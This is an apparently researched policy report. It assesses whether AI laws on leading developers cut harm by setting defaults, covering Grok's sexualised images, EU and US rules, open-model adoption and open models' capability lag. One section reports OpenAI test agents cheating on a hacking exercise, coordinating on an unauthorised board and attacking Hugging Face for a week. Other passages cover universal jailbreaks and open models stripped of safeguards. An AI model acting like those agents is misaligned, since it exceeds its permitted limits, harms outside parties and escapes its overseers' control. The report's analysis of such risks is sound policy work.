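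By October 2026 Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content, and it disclosed further restrictions on Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* also reports Reuters' finding that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even after users said those people had not consented.

### Comparing Grok with the other routes

No single measure covers both Grok and the tools that people run themselves. The available figures count images, the people depicted or the people making the images, and only the image counts allow a direct comparison.

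| | Grok on X | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Images and videos made | About 3 million sexualised images in 11 days (CCDH) | 24,105 explicit items in 41 days on one forum board (Cui and colleagues) |
| People depicted | No count | 3,800 on MrDeepFakes at its peak (Conger and colleagues) |
| People taking part | No count | 2,804 uploaders of model variants, 14.9 million downloads (Hawkins and colleagues) |

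*CCDH's definition of a sexualised image is broader than the one for the forum board.*

Cui and colleagues collected everything posted between 27 January and 8 March 2026 on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask one another for nudified pictures. They sorted the images with software, and counted all 8,203 videos after checking 200 by hand and finding that more than 98% of those were AI-made sexual content. The board's output was about 590 items a day. Grok's was about 460 times as high, at about 273,000 a day during the eleven days of the CCDH study.

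That comparison counts only one of many public venues for images from open models, and most of what people make at home never appears on a forum. The board's material was also explicit, whereas a large part of Grok's showed people in swimwear, and Grok's figure comes from a craze that might have faded without any limits. Even so, if the harm depended only on the number of pictures, the other routes would have to be hundreds of times larger than this board to equal Grok at its height.

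The people depicted are harder to compare. Some of the women in Grok's pictures were influencers or actresses, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X. On the 4chan board, 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities, against 4.7% in earlier studies. Cui and colleagues see this as a shift towards people the users know. The change is probably real, but part of the difference arises because the earlier research covered sites such as MrDeepFakes, which accepted only famous targets. The software that recognised celebrities was also wrong for 12 of 100 test images.

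Surveys can count victims without identifying which tool made the pictures. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% said somebody had generated intimate images of them without consent. The survey came before the surge on X. People can only report images they know about, so the true share could be higher, though some respondents may have guessed.

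In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 50 members with deepfake pornography, of whom 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated images live on the sites. Another category covered 22 members whose names and portraits appeared on pages that linked to a nudification tool. In other cases, the search engine still listed a page whose content was gone or may never have existed.

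Nobody has published a count of the people who made requests to Grok. Knowing how many had used a nudification tool before would be especially useful, because it would show whether Grok drew in new people or just gave existing offenders an easier method. The size of the jump suggests that most were new to such tools. Nobody has measured where they went after 14 January, either. Cui and colleagues began collecting data 13 days later but have no figures from before the surge, so they can't tell whether Grok's users moved to the forum.

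### Casual users and determined offenders

The limits on Grok had the most effect on people who would make such a picture with a button in front of them but would not look for a special tool. They also reduced public exposure, because Grok had posted its pictures in open conversations, often ones the woman pictured was taking part in. One woman wrote to Grok on 5 January, "I didn't give you my permission." Someone who makes an image at home has to publish it before it can humiliate its subject in that way, and a platform can then remove it.

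Defaults other than Grok's also mattered on X. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that the problem of AI-made sexual images there went much further than Grok, and that X blocked the group's research into it. A platform that fixes its own chatbot but lets pictures from other tools circulate makes the images harder to create but only partly limits their spread.

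The default has much less influence on people who make sexual images of children. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material. They cite three sources. One of them, Hawkins and colleagues, found no model designed for photorealistic images of minors and reported that Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models suited to abuse material. The claim therefore depends mostly on the other two, from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces abuse material, and an American counterpart. All three sources predate the surge on X, and the claim concerns which tools offenders use, not how much material they make.

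If it is right, then *w*, the share of the harm done by people who stay on the default, is probably low for this kind of material, even though it may be high for sexualised pictures of adults. Offenders also used closed products. The Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children, according to Indicator. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images in eleven days also suggests that a permissive product adds a great deal to the problem, perhaps partly through users who would never have set up a model at home. A limit on Grok can stop those images, but it would not affect an offender who runs a model on his own computer.

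He also escapes detection. A company that runs a closed model can see what its users ask for, keep records and tell the police, but nobody else sees the requests when a model runs on a private computer. A strict default may therefore push the most dangerous users to private computers, where investigators know least about them. A count of images doesn't measure this effect.

The open-model market has its own leaders, though. A single family of open models produced 66.5% of the videos on the 4chan board. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes the same concentration in sexual video generally, and argues that the choices of the companies that release and distribute models shape how people misuse them. Something similar happened earlier with image models. Uploads of celebrity variants to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the open model Flux.

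Sites that host image models also choose what to allow. Among the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined, 11% of those on Civitai depicted identifiable people, compared with 0.3% on Hugging Face, whose rules forbid content about people without their consent. For Flux variants, the figures were 35% and 14.5%. The rules may not explain the gap, because the two sites attract different users and the researchers filtered them differently. The researchers also suggested banning the few uploaders who make most of the files, but neither rules nor bans would recover files that people have already downloaded.

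### The European ban

Most of the rules that applied to Grok in January dealt with images after someone had made them. The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline, according to Shultz and colleagues. Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has also prohibited systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that nobody may sell these systems, put them into service or use them in the Union. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

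The duty falls mainly on providers, the companies that offer an AI system. They may not put a system on the European market without adequate technical safeguards against such images, like safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). So the ban covers general products like Grok as well as apps built for nudification. National authorities and the EU's AI Office are the main enforcers.

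The ban fits a service that its provider runs and can monitor better than it fits a downloadable model. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, as people also do with open language models, and the developer can't detect abuse on someone else's computer. Shultz and colleagues had asked in October for the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the gateway sites that send visitors to nudification tools. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies were still a draft when the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027.

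A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban's effect, but many such sites are small and operate offshore, so their owners may have little reason to fear a European fine.

On the first day, the Commission asked the larger companies that bring those sites their customers (Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta) whether nudification apps were available through them and what they were doing about it. It says that app stores are often the main way people get these apps, and that search engines are another. A few leading firms control access to many suppliers that the rules don't bind, as Google and Bing do for pornography sites without age checks. Removing an app from two stores would put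 it out of reach of most casual users, but it wouldn't affect a model already on someone's hard drive.

These questions rely on the Digital Services Act, an older EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission was already investigating X over Grok under the same law. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another ban or should have enforced the rules it had. X's risk reports had never assessed Grok. In early December, eleven months after the surge, the Commission had not reached a decision.

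## What rules on leading AI developers change for most users

The EU's ban on nudification tools covers one kind of image. Other laws now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, protect teenagers who talk to chatbots, or test powerful models and report accidents. A rule on leading developers can work through defaults only if those developers supply most users, and whether they do depends heavily on what one counts.

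### People, tokens and downloads

Closed services are far ahead by number of users. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises figures from the company's consumer product lead. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT was losing share to Google's Gemini. Gemini is also closed, so a rule that binds both companies still covers people who switch from one to the other.

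Few of these people pay for AI. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger* (2026) reports estimates from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that nearly half of American consumers use AI and about a quarter use it daily, but only 4.5% had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August. Companies say price is their main reason for moving to open models, but people who use a free chatbot wouldn't save money by switching.

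Other people get AI without asking for it, because Google puts AI-written summaries in its search results. TBPN Digest guesses in *Chinese open source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) that these summaries are the largest single use of language models, but gives no source. If so, the search default that Google pays billions of dollars a year to keep also determines whose AI summaries many people read.

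Counts of text give a different picture. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually bill by the token. Some companies run gateways that pass requests from software to many different models, and they publish what they see. One is Vercel, whose customers build websites and apps. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and its successor, Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, show open-weight models growing very fast in 2026:

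| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% |
| 22 August (one day) | 62% | – |

*The last row comes from Constellation Research's account of Vercel's data.*

The two columns differ because open models are much cheaper. If open models had 36% of July's tokens for 9% of the money, a token from a closed model cost nearly six times as much on average. The growth came from a minority of customers. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June.

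A gateway is a poor sample of the whole market, because a developer who has settled on one closed model usually connects to its maker directly. TBPN Digest claims, again without a source, that OpenRouter, the best-known gateway, carries only 1–2% of the world's tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found substantial use of open-weight models in a study of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. The study was produced by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, and its figures describe people who already wanted a choice of models.

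Company spending is a third source of evidence. Ramp, which handles expenses for American businesses, found that 43.5% of them paid Anthropic in July 2026 and 39.7% paid OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). Only 6.1% of the businesses that spent anything on AI paid a platform that serves open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's economist saw no sign yet that open models were reducing spending on the two leaders. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, called open-weight models "far from the norm in enterprise AI", though more popular in highly regulated industries.

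These measures can all be right at once, because a few heavy users account for most of the tokens. Suppose a thousand people each exchange 5,000 tokens a day with a chatbot, and one programmer runs a coding agent that uses 50 million. The programmer accounts for 91% of the tokens. If the agent then moves to an open model, closed models keep 99.9% of the users but only 9% of the tokens.

BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* (2026), the weakest of these sources, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family passed a billion downloads by January 2026. Downloads don't show how many people use a model, because automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly, while one copy can serve thousands of people or sit unused. Closed models have no downloads, so download counts can be used to rank open models against each other but not to compare them with ChatGPT.

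Researchers are the group most likely to want the model's files. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at which models scientific papers used. Among papers that used a single family of models, 22.0% used Qwen, which made up 49.9% of the open-weight choices. Open models therefore accounted for about 44% of those papers, far above their share among businesses and even further above any plausible share among the public. OpenAI's open-weight model appeared in 0.7%.

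### Products built on models their users never see

The financial company Revolut would be hard to find in most of these counts. Its engineers used to write software with Anthropic's Claude, and some ran up bills of thousands of dollars. In April 2026 Revolut moved them to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it runs on 56 Nvidia chips in the United States. CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely* reports that these chips are enough for about 2,000 people. The engineers' use would not appear in OpenRouter's or Vercel's figures because Revolut runs its own copy of the model.

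Revolut kept Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for exceptional cases, according to David Abitbol, who runs the company's AI operations, although the headline of the article by Hale (2026), in *We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI*, has it cutting out Claude "entirely". Abitbol put the new bill at a tenth of the old one, but according to an outside analysis that CzechCrunch cites, this leaves out cloud services, staff and monitoring. Revolut's team spent several months tuning the system before it cut the wait for a first response from more than ten seconds to 1.6. Few companies could do that tuning themselves, but they can rent the same model from a company that has done it.

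Revolut's engineers know which model they use, but customers of business software often don't. According to Nolan, Thomson Reuters has replaced Claude with a model it adapted from Qwen for reviewing legal documents. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, had customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before it built a new one on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. Harvey says the new model beats the leading American models on complex legal work, but it ran the test itself.

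The same thing is happening in consumer products. In a single month, Google's share of the tokens that personal assistants used on Vercel's gateway fell by more than half, and most of the lost share went to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. People using those assistants probably noticed little. According to 华侨网's *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型，物美价廉且开放权重* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Financial Times report, the delivery company DoorDash gives simpler tasks to a Moonshot model and reserves Anthropic's Fable for the hardest ones.

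The evidence doesn't show that SAP, the German maker of business software, is moving to Chinese models, though it is sometimes cited as doing so. CNA's *SAP swaps costly AI models for cheaper alternatives* carries a Reuters interview in which the finance chief said that SAP had removed some of its most expensive models, but he did not say that the replacements were Chinese or open. SAP (2026) says in its open-source report that it builds on open models such as Mistral-3, from France. In a note to customers, SAP (2026) says that they "cannot change or choose" the model behind its built-in AI features. A few customers do have a say. The finance chief told Reuters that government agencies and regulated companies increasingly rule out models because of where they come from.

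The argument's second premise, that people keep the defaults they are given, holds very well here. But the company that builds the product often chooses the default, and it may choose differently from the people who would have picked ChatGPT. Phone makers in Turkey probably also chose differently from their users once they could choose the search engine. When a software company changes models, all its customers move at once, including those who would never have changed a setting.

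The companies switched models to save money, not to escape a rule, so this isn't displacement in the strict sense, but it shows that switching is possible. If a rule made the leading models noticeably more expensive or less useful to businesses, product makers could switch within months. Most users are chatbot users, who would each have to switch on their own and have much less reason to.

The safety lost by switching away from Claude depends on what the assistant is used for. An assistant that checks contracts gives its users few chances to hurt anyone, so little is lost if Claude's refusals disappear. The risk is greater with a general-purpose assistant on a phone, because a user in distress may confide in it, and the safeguards are then whatever the product maker has kept or added.

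Regulators can usually reach the product maker, though. Nolan reports that Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3 on their clouds for a share of the revenue. If the talks succeed, a company in Ohio or Frankfurt will be able to use a Chinese model through an American supplier with offices and assets. A law can bind that supplier, or the company that puts the model in an app, even when regulators can't reach the laboratory that trained the model and anyone can copy its files. There is no such supplier to regulate when a private user runs the model on their own computer.

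### Rules on what users receive

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. They had until 2 December to add the marks to systems already on sale in August. The article also covers free and open-source AI, much of which is exempt from the Act's other rules.

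The duty applies to the AI system, meaning the finished product, not to the model inside it. A company that offers Europeans an image generator built on an open model must therefore mark the images, just as OpenAI must. But a developer that only publishes a model's files has not necessarily provided a system, and someone who downloads them to make pictures at home can leave the marks out.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day, is narrower. It requires producers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, but not text, and to offer a free tool for detecting it. From 1 January 2027, an amendment passed in 2025 will also require large online platforms to detect such marks and show users what they indicate, and will bar sites that host AI systems for download from knowingly offering ones that do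 not add the required marks.

The second of these duties targets the place where most people find open models, much as Ofcom now does with pornography sites that lack age checks. The platform duty matters at least as much, because viewers cannot see a hidden mark, just as shoppers could not see the length of Netscape's encryption keys. The mark helps only if whoever displays the picture also reads the mark.

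ChatGPT's users make 1.5 billion images a week, according to ClawBeat, so marking rules for a few companies will cover an enormous number of pictures. Most of those pictures deceive nobody. The formula depends on the share of *deceptive* images made by people who use a leading product and leave the mark alone, and nobody has published that share. A political forger can use an open model at home, and may be able to strip the mark from a picture made elsewhere. Someone who fakes a photograph on impulse and posts it from his phone will probably do neither. The surge on Grok suggests that this impulsive group can be very large when the tool is convenient. But a mark would have done little for the women in the Grok pictures, because they weren't complaining that viewers thought the images were real.

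Marking AI images also carries a risk. If most of them are marked, people may start to assume that unmarked images are genuine, which would help forgers who avoid the marks. This mistake becomes more natural as the leading firms comply better.

Rules on companion chatbots, which are designed to keep people company, reach users more directly. California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who operates one for people in the state, whatever the size of the company. Operators must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine, and they must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit pictures for the user. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is more. New York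 has had a similar but shorter law since November 2025.

The law's lack of a size threshold matters because this market extends well beyond the leading developers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that creative roleplay was far more popular on OpenRouter than talk of productivity tools would suggest. Some of that roleplay must come from small companion apps, and the law binds an app's operator whether the app uses an open or a closed model.

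A default suits this kind of harm because the person at risk is the user, so there is no separate wrongdoer, as there is in fraud or theft, who will work to get around the rule. However, a lonely 15-year-old who is attached to a character may be determined to keep it, and the age-check laws showed how quickly people move to other sites when a leading one refuses them.

Some of SB 243's duties are more likely than others to make users switch services. Reminders to take a break don't stop users from doing anything, so hardly anyone will leave because of them. They may not do much good either, since Maier and colleagues found no average effect from nudges that only inform. Blocking sexual images restricts what users can do, which gives some of them a reason to leave.

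How the law applies also depends on what the operator knows about a user's age. A chatbot company that asks for a birthday and accepts the answer will treat many teenagers as adults, much as Australian platforms listed many children as 16 or over. Those teenagers will get the adult default without having to bypass anything.

### Rules on the laboratory

A second group of laws governs how developers of the most powerful models test, secure and report on them, but includes few rules about what the public receives. These laws determine which models are covered by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, a rough proxy for capability.

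| Law | Developers covered | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
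| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

*The revenue is for the previous year.*

The EU requires these developers to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, to reduce the risks they find, and to secure the models and the computers that hold them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the security of unreleased models and the dangers of using them inside the company. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law is similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 is also similar but adds independent audits.

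None of these laws exempts a powerful model just because its developer releases it for free. The EU excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk. California's definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it. A company that adapts someone else's model is usually not subject to the rules for AI laboratories. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training computation. Thomson Reuters and Harvey are probably well below that threshold, so their duties concern their products.

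The revenue thresholds have little to do with how dangerous a company's models are. DeepSeek, which was behind only Anthropic in tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, took in $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to Nolan. At that rate it would earn about $121 million in the year, less than a quarter of California's threshold. Unless an affiliate's revenue put it over the threshold, DeepSeek would have no duty to publish a safety plan, however capable its models became. It would still have to report serious incidents if it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Alibaba is far above the revenue threshold, so Qwen would be covered once it passed the training threshold. It is unclear whether California could enforce any of these rules against either company.

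### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, for seven days. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking exercise, and they looked for ways to cheat on it. An independent review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, Nolan reports. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Some seem to have tried approaches they expected to fail, because the results would be useful to the others. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said that capable agents could get past technical controls and take dangerous actions with no human directing them.

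The harm came from a system in its developer's possession, so the attack would have gone ahead even if everyone in the world had kept ChatGPT's default settings or moved to an open model. A rule that makes the developer contain its agents therefore doesn't depend on users leaving safeguards intact or choosing stricter products over looser ones.

For such cases, *w* in the formula becomes the share of the harm that arises in laboratories the rule binds, instead of the share done by users who keep the default. When only a few companies can build agents able to carry out an attack like this, and the law covers all of them, *w* is close to 1 however many customers leave. It falls as other developers reach the same level, or when many companies run capable open models themselves, which can take few chips (Revolut needs only 56 for 2,000 engineers). This kind of rule therefore has its own version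 of the first premise, about how many organisations can do the dangerous thing, and customers have no direct influence on that.

A high *w* matters little if *k* is low, and the attack suggests that *k* may be low. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the attack happened, and OpenAI's revenue is many times the law's threshold. The law requires a company to write down how it will manage such risks and to follow that plan, but it doesn't specify how isolated a test environment must be. One incident can't show whether companies would have been more careless without the law, but it shows that a company the law clearly covers can still lose control of its agents for a week.

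It is also unclear whether SB 53 required the attack to be reported. The law defines a critical safety incident in four ways. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The secret message board might meet the fourth definition. The company could argue that the agents were in a hacking test at the time, although that test was not designed to bring out deception of OpenAI.

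The EU's wording is broader, and the accompanying code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so it is less certain that they cover a model still in testing.

Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. The detailed account of the July attack came from OpenAI and the two outside organisations it had given access. Audits like those in the Illinois law could require developers to give that kind of access, which matters because outsiders cannot otherwise see how a laboratory runs its tests. The Commission was slow to document even Microsoft's missing browser screen, which anyone could have checked for.

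Some duties on AI developers help protect the defaults users get. If thieves published a closed model's files, anyone who had them could avoid the refusals built into the developer's service. One theft would be enough, just as one unlocked copy of a song was enough for file sharers. Security rules in the EU and California exist partly to prevent this. They protect all the other defaults on a closed model from theft, but they can't stop a rival from training and publishing an equally capable model, which depends on how quickly rivals catch up.

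Testing rules protect against some harms better than others. When a laboratory finds before release that its model gives dangerous advice, it can train the model to refuse, and all its users then get the safer version by default. For harms that ordinary users cause or suffer, such as bad medical answers, this benefits nearly everyone on the leading services. If the danger is that a few people will use the model to build a weapon, how much the refusal helps depends on whether those people can get what they want from another model.

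## Deliberate misuse when open models follow within months

The best open-weight models can now do what closed models could do some months earlier, and people whose requests a closed model refuses have the most reason to switch. Deliberate misuse is therefore the hardest test for the argument that rules on leading firms work by setting the defaults most users get.

### How far behind open models are

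Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to the research group Epoch AI. The gap was 8 points on the group's index, which combines many tests of ability, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the group had estimated the lag at around three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

For deliberate misuse, open models' lag in dangerous abilities matters more than their general lag, and governments have begun to measure it for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that need only a technical background to others that need ten years' experience. The second is a set of simulated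 company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was the best open model AISI tested. It matched closed models four months older on the short tasks, and got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older on the long attack. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the tests don't show what either kind of model could do to a well-protected company.

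The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 hacked about as well as a closed model from February 2026 and was similar in overall ability to one from December 2025.

| Who measured it, and when | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | about 6 months |
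| AISI, during 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |

*The CAISI lags are the months between the release of GLM-5.2 and that of the closed model it matched.*

Several of these figures may be too low. Developers can train on public tests, or on material like them, which raises scores more than ability. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 coded about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test. According to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If so, a general lag of four months is really seven or eight. The post also notes that private tests may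 overstate the gap, because people who run them often rent open models from outside hosts, whose copies may perform worse than the original.

The lag also looks backward. It is the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, so it gives little indication of when open models will match today's best. The 4-to-7-month estimate came from open models that had matched only the generation before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

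Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its researchers wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models of similar ability had "now arrived". Epoch's hacking index is less clear. Its lag of 6 to 7 months would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress how dangerous GLM-5.3 is, but both estimates put the lag at well under a year.

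A private user may have to wait longer, because the strongest open models need more computing power than most people own. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Someone unwilling to wait can rent the hardware, but the rental company could notice what they are doing.

### Similar ability, fewer refusals

SaferAI, a nonprofit, compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind and refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test, so the comparison of hacking ability is incomplete.

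CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model helped build exploits (programs that use security flaws) but blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did. It also seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models. The two groups set different tasks, so both findings could be right. A later British and American test found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with hacking without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

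Closed models also have weaknesses. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", which are general methods for getting past a model's safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can fix a closed model for all its users at once, while nobody can recall the copies of an open model.

Users can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded and share the result. The MIT researcher Stephen Casper found about 7,000 such copies on Hugging Face (Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*), and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* later found more than 8,000. Other users can download these copies without having to remove the safeguards themselves, much as people shared songs once someone had removed the copy protection.

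An open model's default therefore still matters for casual users, most of whom will use the ordinary version or the developer's own website. The same is true of separate filters such as Shieldstral, a small open model from the French company Mistral that screens text and images. A person planning an attack will not install such a filter, but a company building a children's app may well do so.

### Offenders who stay on closed services

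Some people with dangerous aims use closed services anyway. In 2026 it emerged that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. The quoted wording could include users with innocent reasons. Any others revealed their plans to a company that keeps records when they could have used an open model in private.

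A much larger group of determined actors stayed with a closed model. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account (Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*). The companies seem to have wanted the answers for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Open models were no use to them because they wanted abilities that Claude had and open models lacked.

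Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish reports on misuse they have caught. These reports show that some offenders use closed services, but not what share do, because each company sees only its own traffic. A user who gives up after a refusal looks the same in a company's records as one who downloads GLM instead. The number of banned accounts can rise because misuse is growing or because detection is improving. The offenders a company catches are also likely to be the more careless ones, so a reader who treats them as typical will underestimate how determined offenders are.

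Offenders with a strong reason to hide, such as people who make sexual images of children, seem to prefer open models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

People determined to cause harm may lack the skill to do it. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents by non-state groups is zero. This can be read as reassuring, since most would-be attackers fail, but it also suggests that many of them lacked skill, some of which a capable model might supply.

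### Two assumed populations

Without data on who leaves, we can only test how much the answer depends on it. We can do this with the formula *k* × *w*, where *k* is the cut in harm per use and *w* is the share of the original harm done by people who stay.

These figures are all assumptions. Casual users would do 80% of the harm in the first population and 10% in the second, and determined actors would do the rest. Before an open equivalent exists, people who stay on closed services account for 98% of the harm from casual users and 70% of the harm from determined actors. Once one exists, those shares fall to 90% and 20%. Safeguards on the closed services cut harm per use by 90%.

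For the mostly determined population after an open equivalent appears, this gives

*w* = (0.10 × 0.90) + (0.90 × 0.20) = 0.27,

and *k* × *w* = 0.9 × 0.27, or about 24%.

| Assumed population | *w* before | Harm averted before | *w* after | Harm averted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly casual | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |
| Mostly determined | 73% | 66% | 27% | 24% |

*"Before" and "after" refer to the appearance of an open model as capable as the closed one.*

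When the open model arrives, the rule loses about a fifth of its effect in the first population and nearly two-thirds in the second. The figures for the period before it arrives are probably a little low, because people who leave during the lag have to use a weaker model.

A second assumption makes the rule look better than it is. Determined actors also try to get around the closed service's own safeguards, and Far.ai's results suggest that they would succeed on some services. If the safeguards prevent only half of the harm that determined actors do there, the figure for the mostly determined population drops from 40% before to 17% after. The figure for the mostly casual population hardly changes, at 78% before and 67% after.

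The result depends most on the share of determined actors who stay once they have an alternative. If 50% stayed instead of 20%, the rule would avert 49% of the harm in the mostly determined population, about twice as much. We can't estimate this share from the threat reports. The surge of sexualised pictures from Grok probably came from a population like the first, while attacks on hospitals or attempts at biological weapons presumably come from one closer to the second.

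### What a few months are worth

These percentages describe one moment, but the harm from a new ability changes over time because defenders repair the weaknesses it exposes. AISI describes the lag before open models catch up as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. A rough calculation can estimate how much that time helps.

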